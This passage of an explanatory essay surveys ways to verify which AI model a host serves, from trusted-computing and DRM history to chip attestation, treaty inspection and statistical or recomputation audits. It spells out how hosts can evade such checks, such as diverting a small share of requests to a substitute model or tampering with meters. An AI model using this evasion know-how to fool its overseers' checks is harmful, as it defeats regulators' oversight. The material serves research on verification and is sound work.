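Schoen proposed a change that he called Owner Override. In the *Linux Journal* article *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, he explained that an owner who was physically at the machine could tell the chip to sign a report containing measurements of the owner's choice instead of the true ones. An intruder on the network couldn't do this, so a false report would always be the owner's decision. A bank could still learn that a virus had altered a customer's software, but not that the customer had altered it. A company would count as the owner of its employees' computers and could keep checking them.

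Schoen admitted that the override would rule out some useful applications. It would not help prevent cheating in online games, and it would disappoint developers who wanted to trust remote computers without trusting their owners. A relying party that wants to know which model a host is running is in the same position as those developers, because with an override the host could load any weights it liked and send the approved measurements.

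In his reply, *Owner Override* (2003), the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold mainly argued that the override would leave the remote party unable to tell whether any report was true. Attestation would then be useless for DRM and for every other service that has to authenticate software and expects some of its users to be malicious. He doubted that the override would even prevent lock-in, because a company could hide a shared secret inside its own program and refuse to deal with programs that lacked it. He suggested keeping the reports truthful and regulating what companies did with them. Under such rules, a service could turn away insecure software but not a rival's program that was equally secure. He acknowledged that a company can usually find a security reason for excluding a competitor, and said he wasn't sure which approach was better.

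Schoen and Bechtold agreed about what an override would do but disagreed about whether the remote party should be able to learn the truth against the owner's wishes. The answer may depend on who the owner is. Schoen worried about a person at home dealing with a large company, but when a customer checks a cloud provider, the large company has to give the report.

Schoen argued in comments to Intel (2003) that trusted computing could reduce owners' control even if they had to opt in, and EFF (2004) repeated many of the same concerns about the Trusted Computing Group's draft principles. Schoen reported that the companies had so far resisted the override. The larger plan failed anyway, for what Anderson calls both business and technical reasons. Microsoft had hoped to let the author of any document control what its readers did with it, but corporate customers disliked being locked in, and Microsoft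 couldn't get the operating system to support such control. Parts of the hardware survived, and Anderson traces three technologies to the effort: the security chip that records a computer's start-up measurements, the protected areas in Arm's phone processors, and Intel's SGX, an early TEE.

### Keys that leaked and systems that lasted

The DVD is the sceptics' favourite example. The electronics industry added its encryption at the last minute, because Hollywood wouldn't release its best films without it. The key was 40 bits long to satisfy American export rules, and the design was so poor that an attacker had to search only about 16 bits' worth of possibilities:

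2^16 = 65,536

A computer can try that many keys almost instantly. Johansen wrote a program that decrypted the discs. When the industry's lawyers got injunctions against people who posted it, others printed the code on T-shirts and put it into songs. Norway prosecuted Johansen, but a court acquitted him in 2003.

Manufacturers also had mixed motives. Discs carried a region code, meant to stop Europeans from playing American releases early, and customers preferred players that let them turn it off. According to Anderson, every maker therefore wanted to sell the second most insecure player, because it would attract buyers while Hollywood sued the maker of the most insecure one. An AI host that saves money by serving a cheaper model would have a similar reason to prefer a weaker check.

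Even so, studios made a great deal of money from DVDs. By 2008, nearly a decade after the encryption had failed, Disney was earning most of its income from them. Copying a disc took some effort, film files were large and internet connections were slow. This fits the darknet paper's claim that network speed matters more than the strength of the copy protection, but it also means that copy protection can be good enough for business even after it has been broken.

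Blu-ray's designers expected some players to be compromised, so they planned for revocation, which means withdrawing a player's keys so that it can't open new discs. The licensing body was quick to revoke keys. *Full AACSess*, the abstract of a CCC conference talk, describes how people then extracted new keys from other sources, including software updates and a games console's firmware. Revocation protects films that haven't come out yet, but it can't recall a film that somebody has already decrypted.

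Pay television eventually did better at revocation. Each subscriber's decoder took a smartcard containing a master key. In the mid-1990s, pirates copied each new card within months, and by 1995 Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster, was losing 5% of its revenue to them. Sky could hardly afford to replace millions of cards every time pirates copied a new one.

One of the systems, Eurocrypt, could cut off a single card cheaply. It arranged the cards as the leaves of a binary tree, with a key at every branching point and the master key at the top. Each card knew only its own key and those on the path above it. Ten million cards need a tree of 24 levels, since 2^24 is about 16.8 million. To exclude one card, the operator replaced the 24 keys on that card's path and broadcast each new key twice, encrypted under the two keys directly below it, but sent nothing under the excluded card's own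 key:

2 × 24 − 1 = 47 messages

Everyone else could then work out the new master key. Anderson gives the total as fewer than fifty. The operator still had to find out which card the pirates had copied, which was harder when a pirate card contained several subscribers' keys.

The operators eventually won, more or less, by making attacks expensive and pursuing the few people who could still pay for them. They built secret encryption methods into the card's circuitry, so only a handful of laboratories could copy it. They hired many of those laboratories as consultants and took the pirates to court. Chris Cary, who had paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse engineer Sky's card, went to prison, absconded, and was sent back after Sky's private detectives found him in New Zealand.

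Games consoles and iPhones are a stronger case for hardware protection, because they run only code that carries an approved signature, so an owner can't simply remove the checks with a debugger. People have still broken into consoles. When CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a post on a Princeton blog, endorsed Schoen's override in 2003, a reader replied that nobody would need it because, judging by consoles, people would within weeks be selling modifications that faked attestation. Another commenter answered that attacking hardware costs far more than attacking software, and that designers could make the hardware harder to attack. Anderson's account of gaming is closer to the second view. He says that trustworthy software on the player's machine has become well established in gaming, although it remains a constant battle and most of a modern game's logic now runs on the company's server.

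The software industry also mostly escaped the problem by moving programs to servers. A customer who uses a program over the internet never receives a copy to break. Streaming gives less complete protection, because the film still has to reach the viewer's screen, and services such as Netflix still use DRM in the browser to make copying harder. But streaming competes on price and convenience, as Biddle and colleagues had told sellers to do, so fewer people had a reason to break DRM even though it was still breakable. Anderson thinks the fight between Hollywood and the technology industry was essentially over by 2010, with Apple, Amazon, Netflix and Spotify in charge of distribution.

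### Ultra HD Blu-ray and the loss of SGX

For Ultra HD Blu-ray, the licensing body kept the specifications secret and required stronger hardware. On a PC, part of the player had to run in an enclave, a protected area provided by SGX, which Intel introduced in 2015. To watch a disc lawfully, a viewer needed an Intel processor with SGX, a certified drive, an approved display connection and CyberLink's PowerDVD program. Ganesh (2019), in *CyberLink Launches PowerDVD 19 for UltraHD Blu-ray and 8K Videos*, called PowerDVD the only legitimate Blu-ray software for PCs.

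*How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a study of SGX in real products, found that the enclave didn't give the studios the protection they wanted, because PowerDVD accepted machines with outdated firmware. It did so because requiring every customer to update was impractical.

Intel then removed SGX from its 11th-generation Core processors and later generations, and confirmed in a support notice that these chips couldn't play Ultra HD discs. *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (Brinkmann, 2022) brought the news to a wider public in January 2022. GNU attributes the decision to the series of security flaws that researchers had found in SGX. CyberLink couldn't switch to an alternative. A PowerDVD moderator explained on the company's forum in October 2021 that the licence for software players required hardware protection, and SGX was the only kind available.

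In *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies*, CyberLink told customers that it was no longer feasible to support the discs on newer processors and the latest versions of Windows. It advised those who wanted to keep watching to stay with 7th to 10th generation processors, and to check that an update wouldn't remove SGX before installing it. This gave people who had paid for their films a reason to avoid updates, which any enclave depends on for its security. In November 2023, CyberLink ended Ultra HD playback in several versions of PowerDVD.

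In this case the person holding the machine didn't win either. Owners of new PCs could no longer play their legally bought discs on them, because the chip maker had stopped selling the component the scheme relied on. A regulator that accepted evidence from only one kind of chip would run the same risk.

### The same argument about AI chips

In April 2024, the security researcher Chris Rohlf applied this history to AI hardware. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and two think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had proposed building enforcement into the chips. A chip would run a large computation only after checking a signed licence, and would report its use to the licence's issuer. Rohlf (2024) noted that the proposals combined remote attestation with tamper detection, and called them "conceptually very similar" to DRM in design,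 enforcement and implementation. He thought Nvidia's confidential mode could in theory serve as the platform for such a scheme.

His main concern was how the cost of an attack would grow. If R is the cost of working out a method and c the cost of applying it to one chip, then defeating N chips costs

R + cN

If all the chips shared a programming error, c might be close to zero, and an attacker who had paid R once could unlock a warehouse full of them. Biddle and colleagues would have called this "break once, break everywhere". If each chip instead derived a secret key from tiny physical variations in its own circuits, the attacker might need custom equipment to extract each key, and c could be high. Rohlf argued that the cost must at least grow in proportion to the number of chips. He also expected the makers to have trouble fixing errors after the sale, because the people holding the chips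 would benefit from the errors.

CNAS had anticipated the comparison with failed protection schemes and, by Rohlf's account, offered the iPhone as a counter-example. The phone's Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards its keys, has largely withstood attack in recent years, although anyone can buy an iPhone and take it apart. Rohlf accepted this but thought the stakes were too different, because getting around export controls on AI chips matters much more to a government than breaking into a phone. He expected a state to put far more money and effort into attacking the chips than anyone has put into attacking phones. He therefore advised policymakers to assume that an adversary would find and exploit any flaw.

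The iPhone is good evidence that careful design can hold off the attackers who have tried so far. Rohlf gives no example of a state that has defeated comparable hardware, so his prediction is based on states' motives and resources. He points out, though, that physical attacks are usually feasible for a state that can obtain the devices in large numbers, and such a state can ruin many chips while it learns how they work.

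## The case for attestation as one layer of regulation and treaty checks

Many people who work on AI regulation and treaties accept Rohlf's advice to plan for successful attacks, and still want attestation. A film studio's copy protection has failed once a single customer extracts a copy, but a regulator checking which model a host is running can tolerate an occasional successful attack, as long as attacks usually take more money and effort than they are worth or are discovered afterwards.

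Defeating N chips costs R + cN, a fixed cost plus a cost for each chip. Suppose that cheating gains the host G, that inspectors catch it with probability p, and that a host they catch loses L in fines, a licence or a treaty partner's cooperation. Cheating then doesn't pay if

R + cN + pL > G

Better chips raise R and c. Seals, inspections and whistleblowers raise p, and can make up for chips that are only moderately hard to break. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, sets much the same standard. Cheating should cost companies and other private groups more than complying. States can afford far more expensive attacks, so their cheating should leave evidence that inspectors can find.

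### What a regulator would want to know

Suppose a regulator has tested a model and approved it for public use, on condition that the host runs a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. The regulator would want evidence that the model in service is the one it tested and that the filter is running. Binding the weights to the launch measurement, as Modelwrap does, can supply the evidence about the model for one machine. The filter is often a separate program that a hash of the weights doesn't cover, so the measurement has to include the filter and its settings too.

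It is harder to show that the host isn't running an unapproved model somewhere else. Attestation reports come only from the machines that someone challenges, so a host could answer every challenge honestly on half its machines and run an untested model on the other half.

A treaty partner would want the same evidence about a rival's data centres. The host may be the rival state, and neither side will hand over its weights, code or customers' data to prove compliance. The designers of these schemes therefore want hardware to confirm a narrow claim, such as that the deployed model passed an agreed test, and to keep everything else secret.

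### Workload certificates

An ordinary attestation report describes the software a machine started with. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI chips also sign records of the work they do. Meters in the chip would track its activity, for example by counting clock cycles, ideally inside a TEE so that the host can't alter the readings. The chip would then sign the readings, much as it signs its startup measurements, and send them to a verifier.

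The simplest certificate would record only how much computation the chip had done. A more informative one would show whether the work was training, deployment or something unrelated to AI. The most detailed would confirm facts about the model, for example that a particular safety test had taken place. A regulator checking a deployment needs the most detailed kind, because two models of the same size and design can perform the same number of operations.

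The certificates are also only as reliable as the measurements behind them. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a host could tamper with the meters, add pointless calculations to disguise the work, or split it among several data centres so that no verifier sees the whole. Ansari reports that programs trained to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic were right 95% of the time across ten model designs. But those tests used the systems of cooperative cloud providers, and nobody had systematically tested the programs against hosts trying to fool them.

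### Receipts and a guarantee processor

The most ambitious design adds a second processor to monitor the AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call it a guarantee processor in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could read all data and instructions passing in either direction, and encrypt and sign what comes out. Its design would be open source so that rival states could each examine it.

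The guarantee processor would issue receipts, signed records of what data went into a computation and how the chip processed it. Devices could combine their receipts. If devices A, B and C report contributing X, Y and Z operations to a result, another receipt can record the total, X + Y + Z, and a further one can show only that the total was below an agreed limit. The regulator sees the last receipt and learns nothing about the individual chips.

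The devices would issue receipts for inference as well as for training and testing. By linking these receipts, a host could show that the model now serving customers is the one that passed a required evaluation, and that specified safeguards were in place while it ran. A developer could also encrypt its weights so that only approved devices could decrypt them, and only with those safeguards in place. Attestation-gated key release would then depend on the conditions under which the model runs as well as on the machine's software. Petrie and colleagues describe these uses as rough sketches, and aren't entirely confident that all of them would be practical.

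The AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor would share a sealed enclosure. If sensors detected an attempt to open it, a separate circuit would wipe the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs receipts. The circuit could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. The designers keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They call the finished enclosure "tamper-proof", a stronger claim than "tamper-evident". They expect early versions to rely on locks, tamper-evident seals, simple sensors and cameras. Those versions might use the confidential mode of existing chips, with a custom network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server.

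An enclosure that wipes its keys has to avoid false alarms. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate would cause trouble in a large cluster. For example, if each enclosure had one false alarm every ten years, a site with 10,000 of them would have two or three a day. AI chips also give off a lot of heat, which the enclosure has to let out without letting a probe in.

The guarantee processor could never detect some things, such as whether someone using a model to search a program for security holes means to repair or exploit them, because the computation is the same either way. The hardware also wouldn't remove the need for inspectors. Petrie and colleagues first envisioned a more private system in which the chips would enforce agreed rules by themselves and no authority would need to know where they were. They concluded that nobody could justify that much trust in a new device, so early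 versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of each device's owner and location.

### Checking a declaration and accounting for the rest

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how such evidence could fit into a treaty. Their working paper, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, covers uses of AI that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months. A state or company would declare the models, data and code it had used, preferably through technology that kept the details confidential. Inspectors would then have to do four things:

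1. Confirm that the declared models and their outputs came about as the declaration claims. In the on-chip version, the chips' built-in security features ensure that they log traces of their activity, and a confidential analysis compares the traces with the declaration.
2. Test the declared models, data and code for the properties that the treaty requires, such as a low score on a test of help with weapons.
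3. Confirm that the declared work accounts for all the use of the known data centres.
4. Look for data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that nobody has declared.

The comparison in the first step is still an unsolved problem. Baker and colleagues say that even if the chip's system software is trustworthy, future research is needed on how to verify what code ran, and where the model and data were, when the host may have disguised them.

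The third step, which Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting, is the one that could rule out a second model on the spare machines. The host produces receipts for everything its chips did, including idle time, and shows that the total equals the site's capacity and that none of the work was forbidden.

How much this proves depends on the margin of error. At a site with 10,000 chips of 80 gigabytes each, accounts that balance to within 1% could still miss 100 chips working full time. That is far too few to train a leading model quickly, but Llama-3.1-405B at full precision fits on two eight-chip servers, so 100 chips could hold six copies of it. Compute accounting is therefore much better suited to finding a secret training run than a small secret deployment, which is below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to cover anyway. They expect on-chip features to have the smallest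 margins of error of any method in their scheme, which is a good reason to include those features.

### Why the scheme doesn't rely on the chips alone

The on-chip features are one layer of six. Two more layers use separate devices, which record the data passing between chips or measure physical signs such as power use. Baker and colleagues class the guarantee processor with the devices that record data, because it monitors a chip's traffic. The other three layers depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The layers should be largely independent, and each should be able to verify compliance by itself once fully built.

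Baker and colleagues give several reasons for adding more layers to the first. A state may have to rely on chips from suppliers it doesn't trust. Many chips already in use may be too insecure, and replacing them all would be expensive, whereas some external devices could be added to existing machines. Employees can reveal an undeclared data centre that sends no reports. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so states could start them now, although nobody knows how well they would work against a government with loyal staff.

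Redundancy helps only if the layers fail for different reasons. If each of six layers missed a violation half the time, and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it one time in 64. But six layers that relied on the same chip maker's key would be no better than one if somebody stole the key.

### Tamper-evidence and the nuclear comparison

Ansari takes nuclear inspection as the model for this approach. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of the material states declare, and backs them up with site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. It can't make cheating impossible. The corresponding goal for AI chips is to ensure that a state attacking its own chips leaves evidence for inspectors to find later.

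Inspectors wouldn't have to open every machine. If a host has altered a fraction f of its chips and the inspectors examine n chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n

assuming that they always recognise one when they see it. If the host has altered 10% of its chips, a sample of 50 will expose it more than 99% of the time. If it has altered only 1%, the same sample will succeed about 40% of the time, and the inspectors need about 300 chips to reach 95%. A host that wants to cheat on a large scale therefore runs a high risk even from modest inspections. A host that needs only a hundred chips for a secret deployment runs a much lower one.

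The evidence also has to arrive in time. Petrie and colleagues modelled when states would keep to an agreement that limited AI development. They found it stable if detection was fast enough to hold a cheat's chance of winning the race to 75%, if states put the risk of catastrophe from an uncontrolled race at 10% or more, and if they didn't think winning much better than the existing balance of power, with 1.5 times as the rough limit. A simplified version shows how these numbers fit together. Count the existing balance as worth 1, winning as 1.5, and losing or catastrophe as 0. Cheating is then worth

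0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

or almost exactly the same as complying. If faster detection cut the chance of winning to 60%, cheating would be worth only 0.81. These values are guesses about what governments want, but they show that a treaty can survive without certain detection if detection comes early enough.

A backdoor added to a chip at the factory leaves no broken seal. Ansari thinks a state would gain more by corrupting the supply chain in this way than by opening chips one at a time, because the backdoor could be in every chip of a production run. To find it, inspectors would have to compare the chips with their published design, and Baker and colleagues list automating that comparison as an unsolved problem. Tamper-evidence also deters only a host that fears discovery, so it would do little to stop a state that has decided to leave the treaty.

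The comparison with the IAEA also has limits. Chips don't give off radiation that border detectors can pick up, as nuclear material does. The nuclear regime took decades to build and still has serious gaps. It also depends on countries' consent, and Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any scheme that lets the few chip-making countries switch the chips off remotely. Receipts and certificates don't require a remote switch, which should make them easier to accept. Even so, O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls. Objections over privacy and security kept it from wide use.

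### How close the technology is

Ansari's two 2026 surveys use the same labels, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The April survey mainly covers training, and the September one covers models in use.

| Mechanism | Survey | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | April | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation built on commercial TEEs | April | Near-term |
| TEE attestation of workloads, good enough for regulators | April | Requires R&D |
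| Receipts from a guarantee processor | April | Requires R&D |
| Attested inference inside a TEE | September | Near-term, about 2–3 years |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | September | Requires R&D, about 5–10 years |

Attested inference gets the better rating because Ansari thinks that AI companies could adapt existing hardware if a regulator told them to. A certificate for each output would have to tie together the input, the weights, the state of the TEE and the answer. Researchers have designed such certificates, but none of the four large providers in the September survey offers them. (Cohere, whose responses do carry attestation certificates, wasn't among the four.)

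One reason for the lower April rating is out of date. Ansari relied on the 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues for the claim that confidential computing couldn't yet cover several GPUs at once. Asad and Grunseid have since measured confidential computing on eight GPUs in one server. Protecting the hundreds or thousands of chips in a large training run is still much harder, but many models can answer customers from a single server.

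A mechanism rated "near-term" may still be insecure against some hosts, because the September ratings record only whether the underlying technology exists. In a separate analysis of who could defeat the mechanisms, Ansari rates 17 of the 20 inadequate against a host that is a state or has comparable resources. The other three, including attested inference, get a partial rating. These ratings are largely one person's judgements. A second rater checked seven of the September readiness ratings, agreed on five, and was one step more pessimistic on the other two.

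For on-chip mechanisms such as the guarantee processor, the April survey cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. It puts the total at six to eight years or more, so if work began in 2026, enough chips would be in use in about 2032 to 2034. Regulators can demand new chip features only while a few manufacturers make nearly all the advanced chips, and Ansari thinks this leverage could fade between about 2032 and 2036.

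This timetable is behind the main objection to the treaty proposals, which is that they depend on mechanisms nobody has built. Ansari found that proposals for an international AI agency, a chip treaty and a global pause all relied on metering and enforcement hardware that didn't yet exist at the necessary standard. Nobody had fabricated a guarantee processor or tested one against physical attack. Ansari advises governments to fund the research first, because writing such devices into law now would create duties that no one could enforce. The objection is much weaker when a national regulator asks a commercial host to attest which model it serves, since Tinfoil already does this on hardware that anyone can rent.

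### What the law asks for

Laws that set thresholds for AI training don't require a host to prove which model it is serving. The EU AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations until another order revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary arrangements. In September 2026, Ansari found that none of these thresholds attached any duty to inference. Even for training, all three jurisdictions depend on figures that developers report, with no independent technical check.

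The US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have let approved companies run export-controlled models in many more countries, on condition that from 2026 their data centres kept the weights behind a narrow interface that even a rogue employee with physical access couldn't bypass. This requirement was meant to prevent theft, but the hardware enforcing it could also have provided evidence about which model was running. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework.

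The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the study by Petrie and colleagues. They suggest that governments could create a market for chips with attestation and tamper protection before any treaty exists, by requiring both features in the chips they buy for sensitive work or in the security standards for data centres. But standards bodies would first have to write specifications for tamper protection that suits AI chips, because none existed when the study came out in April 2025.

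## The case for checking the outputs or the computation

Attestation reports, workload certificates and receipts all depend on a key inside a chip in the host's possession. Some researchers would rather check what the service produces, which requires less trust in the host's hardware. A relying party can test the answers statistically, have a trusted machine repeat some of the requests, or ask the host for a mathematical proof that the approved weights produced a given answer.

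### Testing the answers statistically

A language model gives each possible next token a probability and then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore answer the same prompt differently each time, so an auditor has to compare many answers. Let P_spec(y | x) be the probability that the specified model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y | x) the probability that the service gives it. Cai and colleagues set out the auditor's choice as two hypotheses:

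H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x

H₁: P_actual(y | x) ≠ P_spec(y | x) for some prompt x

H₀ is the hypothesis that the host is honest, and H₁ is the hypothesis that it has substituted another model. A test's false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags an honest host, and its power is the chance that it flags a dishonest one. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the specified model for comparison. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but an outsider rarely has a trusted copy of a closed one.

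Cai and colleagues considered how a host might try to pass such a test. It could serve a quantised version, which behaves almost like the original. It could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. It could withhold useful data, such as the probabilities of the tokens it picked. Or it could divert only a fraction d of requests to the other model, so that the auditor sees a mixture:

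P_mixed = (1 − d) × P_spec + d × P_alt

Most of the tests Cai and colleagues tried failed. They trained a classifier to tell four models from their quantised versions, and it was right about half the time, no better than chance. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell different models' writing apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one family about 80% of the time. Benchmark scores hardly helped either. On MMLU, a broad exam, the original Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its quantised version 77.8%. On a set of hard science questions, the quantised version scored higher.

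They also tried a more formal test called maximum mean discrepancy. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, then checks whether answers from the same source agree more than answers from different sources. For the smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 even when every answer came from the quantised version. It did better on larger models, but when the host diverted only 20% of requests, its power fell to about 0.05. This matched the false-alarm rate the researchers had set, so the test flagged a cheating host about as often as an honest one.

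The token probabilities were a much stronger signal, but many hosts don't publish them, and a dishonest host that does could stop doing so. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined host, and that TEEs were the most robust solution if hosts would adopt them.

### When the host diverts only some requests

A newer test, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), does better on open-weight models. Honest hosts differ from one another, which makes them harder to test. They choose different temperatures (a setting for how random the picks are), and some penalise repetition or add hidden default instructions. The test therefore treats a host as honest if its answers could have come from the named model under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

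Their test relies on the fact that a host's settings shift all its answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that look odd. It first scores how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprise of the token at position t (the negative logarithm of its probability), and H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of that surprise according to the model. The auditor picks the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, which removes most of the shift caused by the host's settings. The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the host if there are more than the honest configurations would normally produce.

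Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from real services. They required a false-alarm rate of at most 0.10 at each of 26 ordinary honest services, and the highest was 0.069. To measure power, they mixed substitutes' real responses with answers generated from the claimed model on their own machines. With 200 requests and 10% of them diverted, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. Two older tests, including maximum mean discrepancy, had no power against 10% diversion when the researchers adapted them to allow for the same range of honest settings.

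The results for Qwen3.8-27B, with requests like those of a typical user, depend heavily on the substitute. Each figure is the power with 200 requests.

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
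| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

A simple calculation explains why power falls so quickly as the diverted fraction shrinks. In this setting, the test flagged a host only if more than 5 of the 200 answers were atypical. Suppose that 40% of the substitute's answers look atypical (an invented figure) and none of the real model's do. The expected number of atypical answers is then

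200 × d × 0.4

If the host diverts 10% of requests, the auditor can expect 8 atypical answers and has an 81% chance of seeing the 6 it needs. At 5%, the expected number is 4 and the chance drops to 21%. At 1%, the expected number is 0.8 and the chance is about 1 in 5,000. A host that diverts 5% instead of 10% gives up half its savings but cuts its risk of being caught by about three-quarters. The auditor can't simply lower the threshold, because some honest configurations also produce a few atypical answers. Sending more requests helps slowly. Against the outside provider's Qwen3.6, doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the power at 5% diversion from 0.19 to 0.30.

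An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU. But it rarely detects quantisation, because the configurations it accepts as honest include lower-precision versions. All three Qwen services that ran 4-bit weights passed almost every audit. The auditor also has to decide what counts as honest. One service that openly adds its own instructions to every prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although nothing suggests that it served the wrong model.

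A host that cooperates can make such tests stronger. In Zhang, Sun and colleagues' *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), an auditor registers each model beforehand and gives it a secret set of words to favour slightly in its reasoning summaries, the short explanations that some services show beside an answer. The auditor can later check for that pattern without access to the host's machines. A pass is evidence only about the summary. If the host produces summaries and answers separately, another model may have written the answer. Zhang and colleagues say that ruling this out requires either a stronger link between summary and answer or attestation.

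### Repeating requests on a trusted machine

An auditor who can re-run a request can often judge one answer by itself. In Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues' *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), the server that receives requests logs every prompt and answer, along with the model version, the code version and the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the model's random choices, so a second run with the same seed should make the same choices. An isolated verification server re-runs a random sample of the logged requests with a trusted copy of the model, and the security team investigates any large differences. The scheme is mainly meant to catch an intruder who smuggles out a model's weights by hiding them in its answers, but it would also reveal a substituted model.

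Re-running a request takes less compute than the original run because the verification server already has the answer, so it can read the prompt and answer together in one pass instead of generating the answer token by token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that this is often three to five times faster. Checking 1% of requests would therefore add only about 0.2 to 0.3% to the computing bill.

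The obvious check is to ask for exactly the same tokens, but an honest host would often fail it. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, for example,

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on the GPU model, its software, and how many other customers' requests it is handling. This changes the results only slightly, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the text then continues from a different word. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with no random choice of tokens, produced 80 different answers. Special software can keep the order of addition constant. An exact comparison then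 works if both sides use the same hardware and programs, but few real services would meet that condition.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how far each token is from the one the checker would have picked. Many services pick a token by adding random noise g_i to the model's raw score ℓ_i for each candidate i, multiplied by the temperature T, and taking the highest total:

total_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

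The checker uses the same seed to generate the same noise, then subtracts the total of the host's token from the highest total. If the host's token matches the checker's, the gap is zero. If the highest total is 7.42 and the host's token has 7.41, rounding could easily explain the difference, but a total of 4.20 for the host's token would be suspicious. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

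To set the tolerance, the checker runs the approved model many times on trusted hardware and records how large the average gap gets. It flags any host whose average gap exceeds that range. Within 300 tokens, roughly a page of text, this method almost perfectly separated the approved model's answers from those of a model quantised to 4 bits.

The checker needs a wider tolerance if the host is allowed to use several kinds of GPU, and this can hide small changes. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checker had trouble detecting a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when it had to allow for two types of Nvidia chip. A faster version of the method compares compressed records of the model's internal activity and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version. But it can't show that the model chose those tokens, because a host could write any text, run the approved model over it, and submit matching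 records.

Recomputation is much better than a statistical test at catching a host that diverts a few requests. Suppose that the host diverts 5% of them, and that each answer is long enough for the checker to recognise a substitute reliably. The chance of finding at least one diverted answer among 60 chosen at random is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The statistical test used more than three times as many answers but detected the previous Qwen release only 19% of the time at the same 5% rate.

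The checker needs the weights. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the logs are complete and nobody can alter them unnoticed, that the host can't predict which requests the checker will pick, and that the verification server is honest. A developer could meet these conditions to guard against an intruder on its own servers, but a customer or regulator would have to trust a log that the host keeps.

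### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

A proposal presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026 would take the log out of the host's control. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway device for every data cable between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. They wrote with international agreements in mind, where the two sides would struggle to find a chip that both trusted. It would work like this:

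1. The gateway hashes the contents of all the traffic and sends the hashes to the inspecting side. It also removes places where the host could hide a message, by rewriting free fields in the packet headers and evening out the timing.
2. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without processing it, gives the host a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors. The host can therefore confirm that only correct hashes are leaving.
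3. The host stores the original data. It can't change the data later, because they would no longer match the hash.
4. The inspectors choose some hashes at random. The host sends the data behind them to a secure facility, which re-runs the requests without showing the contents to the inspectors.

The gateway contains processors, but each side can watch the ones it doesn't trust. When the device needs random numbers, the two sides generate them jointly with a protocol that prevents either from choosing the result. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. If the host has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the misreported records.

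The gateway can't detect traffic on a cable that bypasses it, so inspectors would have to monitor the building. It also can't prevent secret work inside the cluster, though it can make it hard to get the results out. The host could still hide information in what it sends in, because a prompt can contain almost anything. Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. They leave the re-running to others, so inspectors would still need a method that tolerates rounding differences.

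### Proving that the computation is correct

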